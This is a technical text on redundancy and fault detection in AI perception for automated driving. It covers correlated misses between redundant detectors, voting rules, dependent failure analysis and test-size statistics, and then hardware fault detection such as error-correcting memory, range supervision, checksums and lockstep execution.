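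Teams can combine these options, for example by training a lidar network with its own architecture on its own data. But several sensors do not make a system redundant if one network fuses all their data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) points out that such a network can only be tested directly, as a single system. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives a practical reason for separate channels. Mud on the front camera can spoil perception that relies on every sensor, while a separate radar and lidar channel might still be good enough to drive on.

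The options also differ in how software can compare the outputs. Identical copies should produce identical bits, so any difference indicates a fault. Different networks almost never do, and *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (Caro, Brando and Abella, 2024) argues that software must compare their outputs by meaning. For two detectors, a common rule treats boxes as the same object if the area they share is at least half the area they cover together. With this threshold, two detections of a distant pedestrian may not match. If both boxes are 10 pixels wide and one is offset sideways by 4 pixels, they share 6 pixels of a combined width of 14, or 43%. A system that accepts only objects found by both networks would then discard a pedestrian whom both had found.

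### How correlation reduces the benefit

Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that each network misses a person in a scene, and let *r* be the correlation between the misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both networks always miss the same scenes. The probability that both miss is:

P(both) = pq + r · √(p(1−p) · q(1−q))

The product *pq* is the rate under independence. The other term is the covariance of the misses, which measures their tendency to occur together. If each network misses one scene in a thousand, the formula gives these values:

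| Correlation *r* | Joint misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |

A correlation of *r* = 0.1 between the two networks' misses makes joint misses a hundred times more frequent than if the networks failed independently. When the miss rates are equal and small, *r* is roughly the probability that one network misses a person whom the other has missed. The team installed the second network to detect people the first one misses, and at *r* = 0.1 it fails to detect about a tenth of them.

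Independence is easy to assume without noticing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives example evidence for diversity: two camera-based detectors that each find 85% of objects, and a 2% probability that both cameras miss a vehicle. If the detectors were independent, their 15% miss rates would give a joint miss rate of 2.25%, so the 2% figure holds only if the misses are practically independent. At a correlation of 0.6, both cameras would miss 10% of vehicles. The template does call for a test analysis to demonstrate independence, and notes that the joint rate depends on weather and time of day.

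Relative measures can hide the loss. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the share of the improvement expected under independence that majority voting achieves. If we apply the same idea to two networks with *r* = 0.1, adding the second network reduces misses from 1,000 to about 100 per million scenes, whereas independence would reduce them to one. The effectiveness of 90% looks good, but about a hundred times as many joint misses remain as would under independence.

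### Why separately developed networks fail together

Two teams may never exchange a file and still produce networks with correlated misses. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this for conventional programs. They imagined all the programs that developers might write to one specification, and defined θ(*x*) as the share of these programs that fail on input *x*. This share is a measure of how difficult the input is. If a team picks two programs at random, the probability that both fail is:

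P(both) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the rate under independence. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

In the driving example, suppose 1% of scenes are hard, each network misses a tenth of these, and neither misses anything else. Each network then misses one scene in a thousand, and both miss 0.01 · 0.1 · 0.1 of all scenes, or one in ten thousand. The correlation is 0.099, so the loss is the same as in the correlation table. The networks exchange no information, and their misses are independent within the hard scenes. The joint rate rises only because both networks receive the hard scenes at the same time.

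Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation number could describe such behaviour, and a variation of the example supports them. Suppose that one scene in ten thousand is impossible for every network, perhaps because glare completely hides the person, and that all other misses are independent. If each network still misses one scene in a thousand, the correlation between two of them is again about 0.1. A third network would cut joint misses to one scene in 100,000 in the original example, but would hardly reduce them here. The team therefore has to examine the scenes that both networks missed as well as count them.

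*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller, extends the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. The joint failure rate is then the mean of θ_A · θ_B, the product of the two difficulties. If scenes that are hard for one method are easy for the other, this rate can fall even below *pq*. This is the best theoretical argument for combining different sensors. For example, low sun dazzles a camera but hardly affects a lidar.

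### Choosing a voting rule

With more than one detector, the arbiter needs a rule for which objects to accept. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compare three: accept an object if any network reports it, if at least half do, or if all do.

| Rule for accepting an object | Scenes in which the person is lost |
|---|---|
| One network alone | 1 in 1,000 |
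| Any of two networks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any of three networks | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least two of three networks | 1 in 3,600 |
| All three networks | 1 in 370 |

Majority voting among three networks protects the pedestrian less well than accepting any detection from two. Requiring all three to agree is worse than using a single network. In scenes that more than half of all possible networks would miss, adding networks to a majority vote makes the result worse. Eckhardt and Lee demonstrated this effect in their model. They also calculated how many programs a majority vote needs to bring the system failure rate below one in a billion when the programs' average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. They found that it needed seventeen programs when some inputs were difficult for all of them, compared with five if the programs had failed independently.

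To meet the requirement not to report an occupied path as free, the system should therefore accept a detection from any one network, although this causes more unjustified braking. Nagao and Machida choose between rules partly by mean average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false detections. With four different networks, the majority rule scored 0.609 and the any-network rule 0.588. A team that chose by this score would pick the majority rule, which misses more pedestrians.

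### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Eckhardt and Lee invented their distributions of difficulty because they had almost no data. Knight and Leveson supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification, without discussing the task with one another. Each program had to determine from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, it had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had undergone several million tests.

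Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on all of the same inputs. If these two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one.

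Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when numerical precision is limited. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also qualifies. Knight and Leveson did not attribute either mistake to the specification. Roughly half of the faults they found occurred in two or more programs.

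The experiment used one application and small programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written mostly by students with less than a year of professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised it, and the two researchers responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They concluded only that redundant programs may be less reliable than independence predicts, but may still be worth having. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton later showed that such systems can deliver useful gains even without independence, while Bishop identified ambiguities and omissions in the specification as important sources of shared faults. Bishop's point is particularly relevant to neural networks, because nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like. Two teams will fill that gap with examples, often from the same public datasets.

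### Measured correlations between networks

*On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems* (Brando, Serra and colleagues, 2023) presented redundant and diverse networks as a way to reconcile deep learning with functional safety standards. The work is part of the SAFEXPLAIN project, and CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* lists later project papers on ensembles and on comparing redundant outputs by meaning. How much redundancy helps depends on how strongly the networks' errors correlate.

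Gottschalk and colleagues measured independence in pairs of small image classifiers. They varied whether the two networks had the same training data, architecture and weight initialization method, and repeated each combination ten times. They ran the experiments on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Training data | Correlation on EMNIST | Correlation on CIFAR-10 |
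|---|---|---|
| Same for both networks | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference to the correlation between the networks' errors. The networks shared nearly all their errors on the images where they were most confident, with correlations of 0.99 to 1, and these are the images where a team would least suspect an error. On the images where the networks were least confident, correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.45. An alarm that relies on disagreement between networks would therefore miss most of the confident errors.

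Gottschalk and colleagues also added a training term that penalised shared errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, a simple stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but still not enough to justify the smaller tests that independence would allow. These networks were much simpler than a vehicle's detector and made errors on roughly 10% to 34% of images. Their correlation of 0.6 therefore can't be assumed for detectors that miss one person in a thousand, but the experiments make a value near zero implausible as a starting assumption.

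Nagao and Machida's measurements from October 2026 are closer to driving. They collected 2,000 images from each of five forward-facing cameras in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They measured the average share of objects per image that every detector in a group got wrong, either by missing a real object or reporting a false one.

A single network, YOLOv8n, got 19.4% wrong. With a second, different model on the same camera, the errors common to both were 9.6%, and with five models the errors common to all were 4.4%. With one model and all five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart, the common errors were 9.7%, so one additional model helped about as much as four additional cameras.

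Their results for pairs of models also allow a rough estimate of the correlation. If both networks in a pair have the same error rate, that rate is half the sum of the two measured percentages in the table below. The last two columns are calculated on this assumption.

| Pair of models | At least one wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 32.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.2 |
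| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 27.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.4 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 23.2% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 0.7 |

Two models of the YOLO family share most of their errors, while models from different families share fewer. Gottschalk and colleagues found that architecture hardly matters, but they changed it only by adding one layer to a very small network, so the two results may not conflict. Modest changes to a design probably do little to reduce shared errors, and a team that buys two versions of the same product line should expect little protection from the second.

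The simulator results come from a single virtual town and combine missed and false objects, whereas the driving example needs figures for missed objects alone. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise limits its conclusions to the datasets and models it examined, and notes that theoretical bounds on such correlations would be desirable. Without such bounds, a team has to measure the correlation for its own pair of networks, and again after retraining either one.

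### One encoder per sensor, one shared representation

In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (January 2026), Kirchner and colleagues propose building redundancy into the network itself. The network is a transformer, which learns how much weight to give each part of its input. Each sensor has its own encoder, a group of layers that converts the sensor's data into an array of numbers. All encoders write into one shared latent space, meaning that their arrays have a common format that lets the transformer combine them. Decoders then derive outputs such as object boxes or driving commands from the combined array.

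The paper claims that if one sensor fails, the others keep supplying usable features, provided they contain enough information for the task. It compares the separate encoders to redundant subsystems without common cause failures, and the learned fusion to a hardware voter.

The comparison with a voter is the weak point. A voter applies a fixed rule that engineers can check, while the transformer learns its weighting from data. Suppose the camera encoder gives a person the value 0.1, the lidar encoder gives 0.9, and the decoder reports a person above 0.5. If training has taught the fusion to give the camera a weight of 0.8 in clear daylight, the combined value is:

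0.8 · 0.1 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.26

The decoder reports no pedestrian, although the lidar encoder responded strongly. An arbiter that accepts any detection would have stopped the car. Real transformers combine thousands of numbers, but they have the same structural problem because every sensor's path to the output passes through the shared representation. As with two heads on one backbone, an error in the shared part makes both channels fail. Training all the encoders together could also make one dependent on another, so the lidar encoder might never learn to recognise pedestrians that the camera usually detects.

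The proposed implementation weakens the claim further. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills the gaps between them, and processes the result with one standard vision transformer. Camera and lidar data therefore share an encoder, and a wrong calibration value misplaces the lidar data for every later step. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of separate encoders and "verifiable independence between signal paths".

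Kirchner and colleagues present a concept but no fault experiments, and they leave verifying that the representations are independent to future work. That work would have to include sensors that deliver plausible but wrong data, which is a harder case than a missing signal. Until such results exist, an assessor should count the whole transformer as one element. The transformer could still be a good detector, and a separate lidar check outside it could provide the redundancy.

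### A dependent failure analysis for the example

In a dependent failure analysis, engineers list everything that two supposedly redundant elements share and ask whether each shared item could make both fail. In the driving example, they should examine the camera network with each of its candidate partners, a second network on the same camera and the lidar check. The analysis should cover the power supply, processor and clock, as it would for any other electronics, and also the causes below, which are more specific to perception.

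| Shared cause | How both could miss the same person | Pairs affected | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | A contractor labels crouching people as empty road, and both networks learn this | Two networks | Separate contractors and labelling instructions; cross-checks on a sample |
| Pre-training | Both networks start from weights trained on the same public photographs, which show few wheelchairs | Two networks | Different starting weights; tests on groups that are rare in the public data |
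| Compiler and operator library | A conversion error rounds low scores to zero | Two networks; the lidar check too if it uses the faulty tool | A different toolchain for one channel; comparison with the original models |
| Sensor | Dirt on the lens hides the person | Two networks on one camera | A different sensor; detection of a blocked lens |
| Calibration and time | A wrong mounting angle or time stamp places the person outside the path | Any pair that uses the same values | Separate calibration; continuous monitoring of both |
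| Weather | Fog hides the person from camera and lidar | All pairs | Lower speed or no operation in fog; measurement of joint misses in fog |

The lidar check avoids the errors from labels and pre-training because it is not trained on data. Replacing it with a lidar network trained on camera labels projected onto the lidar points would remove this advantage.

Calibration and timing deserve special attention because each sensor can appear to work correctly while their combined output is wrong. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies such faults and warns that frozen images, delays and calibration errors can cause fusion methods that assume independent sensor errors to fail.

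Opinions differ on how far using different sensors solves the problem. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) states that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors. It concedes that bad weather affects both camera and lidar, but argues that the camera would miss objects while the lidar would report false ones because of reflections from particles in the air. The argument has some merit, since false reports do not hide a pedestrian if the arbiter accepts any detection. But lidars also miss objects, as with the dark coat in the rain. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* adds that radar and lidar may both fail to recognise a stationary object because their algorithms struggle to separate it from the background. It concludes that using different sensor principles can often minimise common performance limits but not entirely eliminate them.

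That framework uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes with a probability for each effect, to calculate the influence of common factors. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1% of scenes are foggy. In fog, the camera network misses 5% of people and the lidar check misses 2%. In clear air they miss 0.05% and 0.01%, independently of each other.

P(both) = 0.01 · 0.05 · 0.02 + 0.99 · 0.0005 · 0.0001 ≈ 1 in 100,000

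Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give about 3 in 10 million, which is too low by a factor of more than 30. Almost all joint misses happen in fog. If the function were disabled in fog, the joint rate would fall to 5 in 100 million, a far greater improvement than adding another camera network could achieve. This clear-air figure is still valid only if the team has not overlooked another common factor.

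### How much testing a joint miss rate requires

Suppose the team wants to show that both networks miss the same person in fewer than one scene in a million. If the true rate were *P*, the probability of seeing no joint miss in *n* independent scenes would be (1 − *P*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

n ≥ −ln(0.05) / P ≈ 3 / P

For *P* = one in a million, the team needs about three million scenes with no joint misses, or about 4.7 million with one.

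Redundancy appears to reduce the amount of testing needed. If the networks' misses were independent, it would be enough to show that each network misses fewer than one scene in a thousand, which takes about 3,700 scenes per network at a slightly stricter confidence level. *On a Formal Model* uses this reasoning to reduce a test from the order of a billion examples to the order of 100,000. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) also describes potential savings from testing redundant channels separately, but requires either an analysis that verifies their independence or a statistical model that includes their dependence.

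Verifying independence eliminates the reduction in test scenes gained by assuming it. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that, even if the true correlation is exactly zero, showing that it is small enough takes about as many scenes as testing the joint rate directly, here roughly three million. In the small test of 3,700 scenes, each network would miss only about four people, too few to reveal whether their misses coincide. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for conventional software at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

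The three million scenes must also be independent, and each must contain a person in the car's path. Twenty images of one pedestrian count as roughly one scene. If a test car met one suitable scene per kilometre, it would have to drive three million kilometres. Gottschalk and colleagues put the cost of labelling one image by hand at €0.78 to €22.50, so labelling one image per scene would cost between €2.3 million and €68 million. Automatic labelling would be cheaper, but the network that produces the labels might miss the same people as the networks under test.

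This is feasible for a carmaker, but the result may not be good enough. If 100,000 cars each encountered ten occupied paths a day, a rate of one joint miss per million scenes would mean that both networks missed a person about once a day across the fleet, leaving only the lidar check to stop the car.

Disproving independence takes much less effort than proving it. In the earlier example, 1% of scenes were hard and both networks missed the same 1% of these. A test with 300 hard scenes would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one joint miss. If the overall joint rate were really one in a million, that chance would be at most 3%. The team should therefore collect a few hundred scenes with fog, glare, crouching people and unusual clothing before it runs the large test. If the pair fails this smaller test, the team cannot claim a joint miss rate of one in a million. If the pair passes, the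 team still needs the three million scenes, because the smaller test may leave out hard cases that nobody thought of.

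## Detecting hardware faults during inference

A well-trained network can still miss a person if the processor makes an error during inference, when the network processes new images. Cosmic radiation can flip a bit in memory, and wear can permanently damage a circuit. If the hardware does not report the error, engineers call the wrong result silent data corruption. Comparing outputs with a second, different network is a poor way to detect it, because the two outputs rarely match exactly even on fault-free hardware.

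### From a flipped bit to a wrong object list

Many networks store numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. The mantissa holds the digits, and the exponent sets the power of two that multiplies them:

value = ± 1.mantissa · 2^(exponent − 127)

The weight 0.5 equals 1.0 · 2⁻¹, so its exponent field contains 126, or 01111110 in binary. One flipped bit changes the weight as follows:

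| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 · 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 · 10³⁸ |

If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit float, flipping a mantissa bit changes it by at most 0.25, while flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) found that the weights of three image classifiers clustered around zero. For such numbers the highest exponent bit is always 0, so flipping it always produces a huge value. The next three bits are almost always 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight towards zero. Nearly all the misclassifications caused by flipping a single bit in a weight came from the highest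 exponent bit.

With 8-bit integers, the damage is smaller. Suppose one step represents 0.01, so the number 50 represents the weight 0.5. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.51, and flipping the highest gives −0.78. A single flip changes the weight by at most 1.28, but the error is harder to notice because every 8-bit pattern is a plausible weight. Larger errors can still occur in the 32-bit registers where the processor adds up the products, and in the scale factors that convert integers back into real quantities, which are often floating-point numbers. One exponent flip in a scale factor can corrupt everything it multiplies.

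A convolutional layer applies each weight at every position in the image, so one wrong weight corrupts a whole output channel. The next layer combines all channels, so the error can then reach every value. The wrong weight also affects every later image until the software reloads it. An error in an activation, a value that one layer passes to the next, affects fewer values at first. With 3 × 3 windows, it reaches nine positions in each channel of the next layer, and processing the next image overwrites it.

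Many errors disappear before they reach the network's output, an effect known as masking. Common activation functions replace negative numbers with zero, so a value that an error has made hugely negative becomes zero. Pooling layers keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, so they drop one that is wrongly small.

An error that survives can produce the most dangerous message, an empty list marked as valid. Enormous values can add up to infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Testing whether NaN is greater than any number returns false, so post-processing code that keeps boxes with a score above 0.5 will discard every box. The code should test for NaN and infinity explicitly and send validity 4 (internal error).

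### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory adds check bits to each stored word, commonly 8 for every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the processor reads the word, the memory controller recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. A single flipped bit causes mismatches in exactly the groups that contain it, so the pattern of mismatches identifies the bit, and the controller restores it. If two bits have flipped, the controller can detect the error but not correct it. Three or more flips can cause a wrong correction.

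This scheme needs 12.5% more memory and additional circuits. Geissler and colleagues note that designers often protect only selected memory blocks because of the cost. In the driving example, the software could check unprotected memory using the check value that the loader already verifies at start-up. If this check ran only at start-up, a weight corrupted by a later bit flip would stay in use for the rest of the trip. A background task that rechecks all 7 megabytes every 100 ms would read only 70 megabytes per second and would find the error within about two images.

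Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested double bit flips because standard error-correcting memory cannot repair them. It can still report them, so the protection depends on how the software responds. In the example, the detector should send validity 4 and reload the weights. If the driver software only logs the error, the car continues with a wrong weight.

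Error-correcting memory does not protect against wrong arithmetic, because the memory stores a wrong result with check bits that match it. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the logic of a data-centre GPU, one at a time, while it ran 63 small test programs. Although the GPU's caches and memory had error correction, about 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, compared with 28,000 that hung or raised an error.

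### Activation range supervision

Range supervision looks for values that the network never produces in normal operation. Developers run the finished network on many ordinary images and record the smallest and largest activation after selected layers. During driving, the software compares every activation at these points with the recorded bounds. If a value falls outside them, the software either raises an alarm or replaces the value. The method needs no retraining and only a few simple operations per value.

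Geissler and colleagues built a prototype safety case around it in 2021, using the classifiers ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet with 32-bit numbers. They took the bounds from 143,000 training images. Then they flipped one random bit per test image, in either a weight or an activation, and recorded whether a previously correct classification changed.

| Network and location of the flip | Flips that changed the class | Changed classes with an alarm | Alarms with a changed class |
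|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, weight | 1.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| ResNet-50, activation | 1.3% | 100% | 98.0% |
| VGG-16, weight | 2.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16, activation | 1.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| AlexNet, weight | 2.2% | 98.9% | 100% |
| AlexNet, activation | 1.3% | 99.4% | 91.3% |

They tested correction separately, with flips only in the sign and exponent bits. Replacing each out-of-range value with zero cut the rate of wrong classifications to about 1% or less for weight faults and below 0.5% for activation faults, reductions by factors of more than 50 and 38, respectively. Replacing the value with the nearest bound worked much less well for weight faults. This is plausible because a wrong weight affects a whole channel, which then stays at its highest permitted value.

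A further test used ResNet-50 on pictures from traffic cameras. Activation faults most often changed the result to "background", meaning that a car would overlook a road user. The correction reduced these dangerous errors by roughly the same proportion as other errors.

For the detector in the driving example, the alarm is more useful than the correction, because setting activations to zero may also erase signals that indicate a person. The function tolerates one missing result, so the detector should report an internal error and process the next image.

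An unusual but fault-free image can also exceed the bounds. Geissler and colleagues saw no such false alarm, but they tested these classifiers on only 1,000 images. That result is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or about one false alarm every 17 seconds at 20 images a second. A vehicle project needs far more fault-free driving data to set the bounds.

The high detection rates also depend on the kind of fault. Geissler and colleagues flipped single bits in memory, which does harm mainly by creating huge numbers. The permanent logic defects that Tung and colleagues simulated rarely created such numbers. Of the corrupted values, 1.01% were NaN or infinity and 50.68% were zero. Most of the rest were ordinary-looking numbers, with errors more common in the low bits than in the exponent.

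The lower bound was zero throughout Geissler and colleagues' networks, so range supervision would have accepted about half of these corrupted values. A layer full of zeros is especially dangerous in an object detector because it looks like an empty scene. Tung and colleagues found that faults in the GPU's control logic often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one streaming multiprocessor, a block of computing units with its own scheduler.

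Many of these zeros were left over from before the calculation, because the defect had stopped the GPU from writing a result. In a floating-point network, software can make missing results visible by filling each output buffer with NaN instead of zero before the layer runs. This adds memory traffic, and it does not work for 8-bit integers, which have no spare bit pattern to mark a missing result. For integers, range supervision should also check the 32-bit sums, because conversion to 8 bits limits even a very large sum to 127.

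### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Inference engines usually compute convolutions and most other layers as matrix multiplications. A checksum can verify these multiplications because there are two ways to calculate the sum of each row of the result. Huang and Abraham introduced this method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance, in 1984.

Suppose the activations are A and the weights are B:

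A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = A · B = [19 22; 43 50]

The semicolon separates the rows. The check has four steps:

- Add up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15.
- Multiply A by these sums. This predicts the row sums of C: 1 · 11 + 2 · 15 = 41 and 3 · 11 + 4 · 15 = 93.
- Add up the rows of the calculated C: 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93.
- Compare. Both rows match, so the check passes.

Suppose a flipped bit turns the 22 into 30. The first row then adds up to 49 instead of 41, an error of 8. *V-ABFT* (2026) explains how a second checksum can locate the error by counting the first column once and the second column twice. The second checksum's predicted value for the first row is 63, but the faulty row gives 19 + 2 · 30 = 79. The difference is 16, and 16 divided by 8 is 2, so the error is in column 2. Subtracting 8 from the 30 restores the 22. The repair is valid only if the row contains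 a single error.

The team should calculate the row sums of B once, from the released model, and store them in the vehicle so that the check also detects weights that change later. If the software instead calculated the sums after a weight had changed, both sides of the comparison would contain the same error.

For two 512 × 512 matrices with stored row sums, the prediction adds only about 0.2% to the number of multiplications. Moving the data can add more overhead. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of language models, points out that checksums need additional memory accesses in programs that already spend much of their time waiting for memory. The study protects only the most vulnerable layers and reports that this recovers most of the lost accuracy with a fraction of the overhead.

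Floating-point arithmetic complicates the comparison because rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even without a fault. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports an error only if the difference in some row exceeds:

k · u · ‖A‖ · ‖B‖

Here *k* is the number of products in each sum, *u* is the relative rounding error of the format, and ‖A‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. No correct row sum of C can exceed ‖A‖ · ‖B‖. With 1,000 products in 32-bit arithmetic, the tolerance is 0.006% of that maximum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, it would be 390%, so the check would miss almost every error. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) is about finding a better threshold for this format. Tung and colleagues note that the GPU's matrix units add up bfloat16 products in 32-bit registers, so checking the sums before the GPU rounds them avoids much of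 the problem.

Integer arithmetic has no rounding, so the two sums must match exactly. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tested checksums for 8-bit inference by flipping bits in the summing registers of an NVIDIA Hopper GPU. The method repaired 59 injected faults exactly and recalculated the result for one more. No repair introduced a new error, but with only 60 trials, the true rate of such errors could be as high as 5%.

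A plain checksum misses errors that cancel out. If 19 becomes 27 and 22 becomes 14, the row still adds up to 41, and only the position-weighted sum reveals the change. Checksums also miss errors in the steps between multiplications, such as activation functions and box selection. They catch a result that is wrongly zero if the check runs on a healthy unit. If a defective unit produces zeros for both the result and the predicted checksum, the two match and the check misses the error.

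Transformers need a modified check because their attention layers multiply arrays that the network calculates during inference, so developers cannot store row sums in advance. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) reorders the calculation so that one checksum covers an attention layer, and computes that checksum alongside the layer's normal calculations. *FT-Transformer* (2025) combines checksums with limits on activation values.

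*ReaLM* (2025) criticises exact comparison because networks tolerate many small errors, and recalculating the result after such an error wastes time. In the driving example, however, a repeated run takes 25 ms and hardware faults are rare, so avoiding unnecessary reruns would save little time. A small mismatch may also be an early sign of a defect that will later produce larger errors.

### Repeated execution

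The most general check is to run the whole network twice and compare the results. It covers every step, including those that checksums miss. But the network in the example uses the accelerator for 25 ms in each 50 ms cycle, so a second run would leave no accelerator time for other programs.

The team could use a check that takes less compute and repeat the run only if that check raises an alarm. The network normally finishes 45 ms after the camera exposes the image. A repeat would finish at 70 ms, and the object list would be ready at 75 ms, well within the arbiter's limit of 150 ms.

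Selective repetition is another compromise. Suppose the layers that take 20% of the running time account for 80% of the dangerous errors. Repeating only these layers adds 20% to the running time and can catch at most 80% of the dangerous errors. The team has to find the vulnerable layers by experiment, and retraining may change which ones they are.

Running the same calculation twice on the same circuit does not detect a permanent defect, because both results contain the same error. Microcontrollers for ASIL D functions commonly use lockstep, in which two identical cores execute the same program and a circuit compares their outputs. A voltage dip can disturb both cores at the same moment, and the comparison misses the fault if both make the same error. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) explains that one core usually runs slightly behind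 the other so that a disturbance affects them at different points in the program and causes different errors, which the comparison can detect.

GPUs normally have no such mechanism. *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms* (Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues, Barcelona Supercomputing Center, 2019) reproduced the effect in software on an off-the-shelf NVIDIA GPU. A lockstep microcontroller copies the input data twice, starts two copies of the GPU program in separate queues, fetches both results and compares them. It starts the copies one after the other, so the second lagged by 9 to 18 microseconds in the paper's measurements.

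The two copies must also run on different multiprocessors, or one defect could corrupt both. In the experiments, this happened automatically when both copies fitted on the GPU together. The copies may use the same circuits if the program is so short that it finishes before its copy starts, or so large that it leaves no room for the copy. Alcaide and colleagues recommend running short programs on the microcontroller and splitting large ones. Two test programs were about 2.5 times slower when split than when their copies ran in sequence.

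The method has three weaknesses. NVIDIA does not publish how its GPUs assign work to multiprocessors, so Alcaide and colleagues can observe the separation but not guarantee it. They also assumed, without checking, that the initial delay lasts throughout the run. A GPU may also add numbers in a different order each time, so two correct results can differ slightly. The comparison therefore needs a tolerance, and it misses errors smaller than that tolerance.

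The Barcelona group's companion paper, *High-Integrity GPU Designs for Critical Real-Time Automotive Systems*, proposes small changes to the GPU's scheduler that would guarantee the separation. One option gives each copy half of the multiprocessors, which in simulation took at most 10% longer than running both copies without restrictions. Another runs the copies in sequence from different starting points, which took up to 99% longer. By 2023 the group had a software method for Intel hardware. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* claims the first strong guarantee that redundant threads use physically different execution units.

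The four mechanisms cover different faults, so a design can combine them:

| Fault | Error-correcting memory | Range supervision | Checksum with stored weight sums | Second run on other circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit in a stored weight | Corrects it | Detects it if an activation leaves its range | Detects it | Misses it if both runs read the same memory |
| Wrong result from a multiplication | Misses it | Detects it if the error is large | Detects it unless errors cancel | Detects it |
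| Layer output wrongly zero | Misses it | Misses it if zero is in range | Detects it if the check itself works | Detects it |
| Wrong result in box selection | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |

For the example, error-correcting memory and exact integer checksums are a sensible basis for detecting hardware faults. The post-processing code can run on lockstep cores because it needs little computing power.

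### The single-point fault metric

For random hardware faults, unlike for software, ISO 26262 sets numerical targets. One of them is the single-point fault metric in Part 5, the hardware part of the standard. It measures the share of the hardware's failure rate that does not lead directly to a violation of the safety goal:

metric = 1 − (rate of dangerous faults that no mechanism controls) / (total failure rate)

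Engineers usually quote targets of at least 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D. A team should check these figures against the standard.

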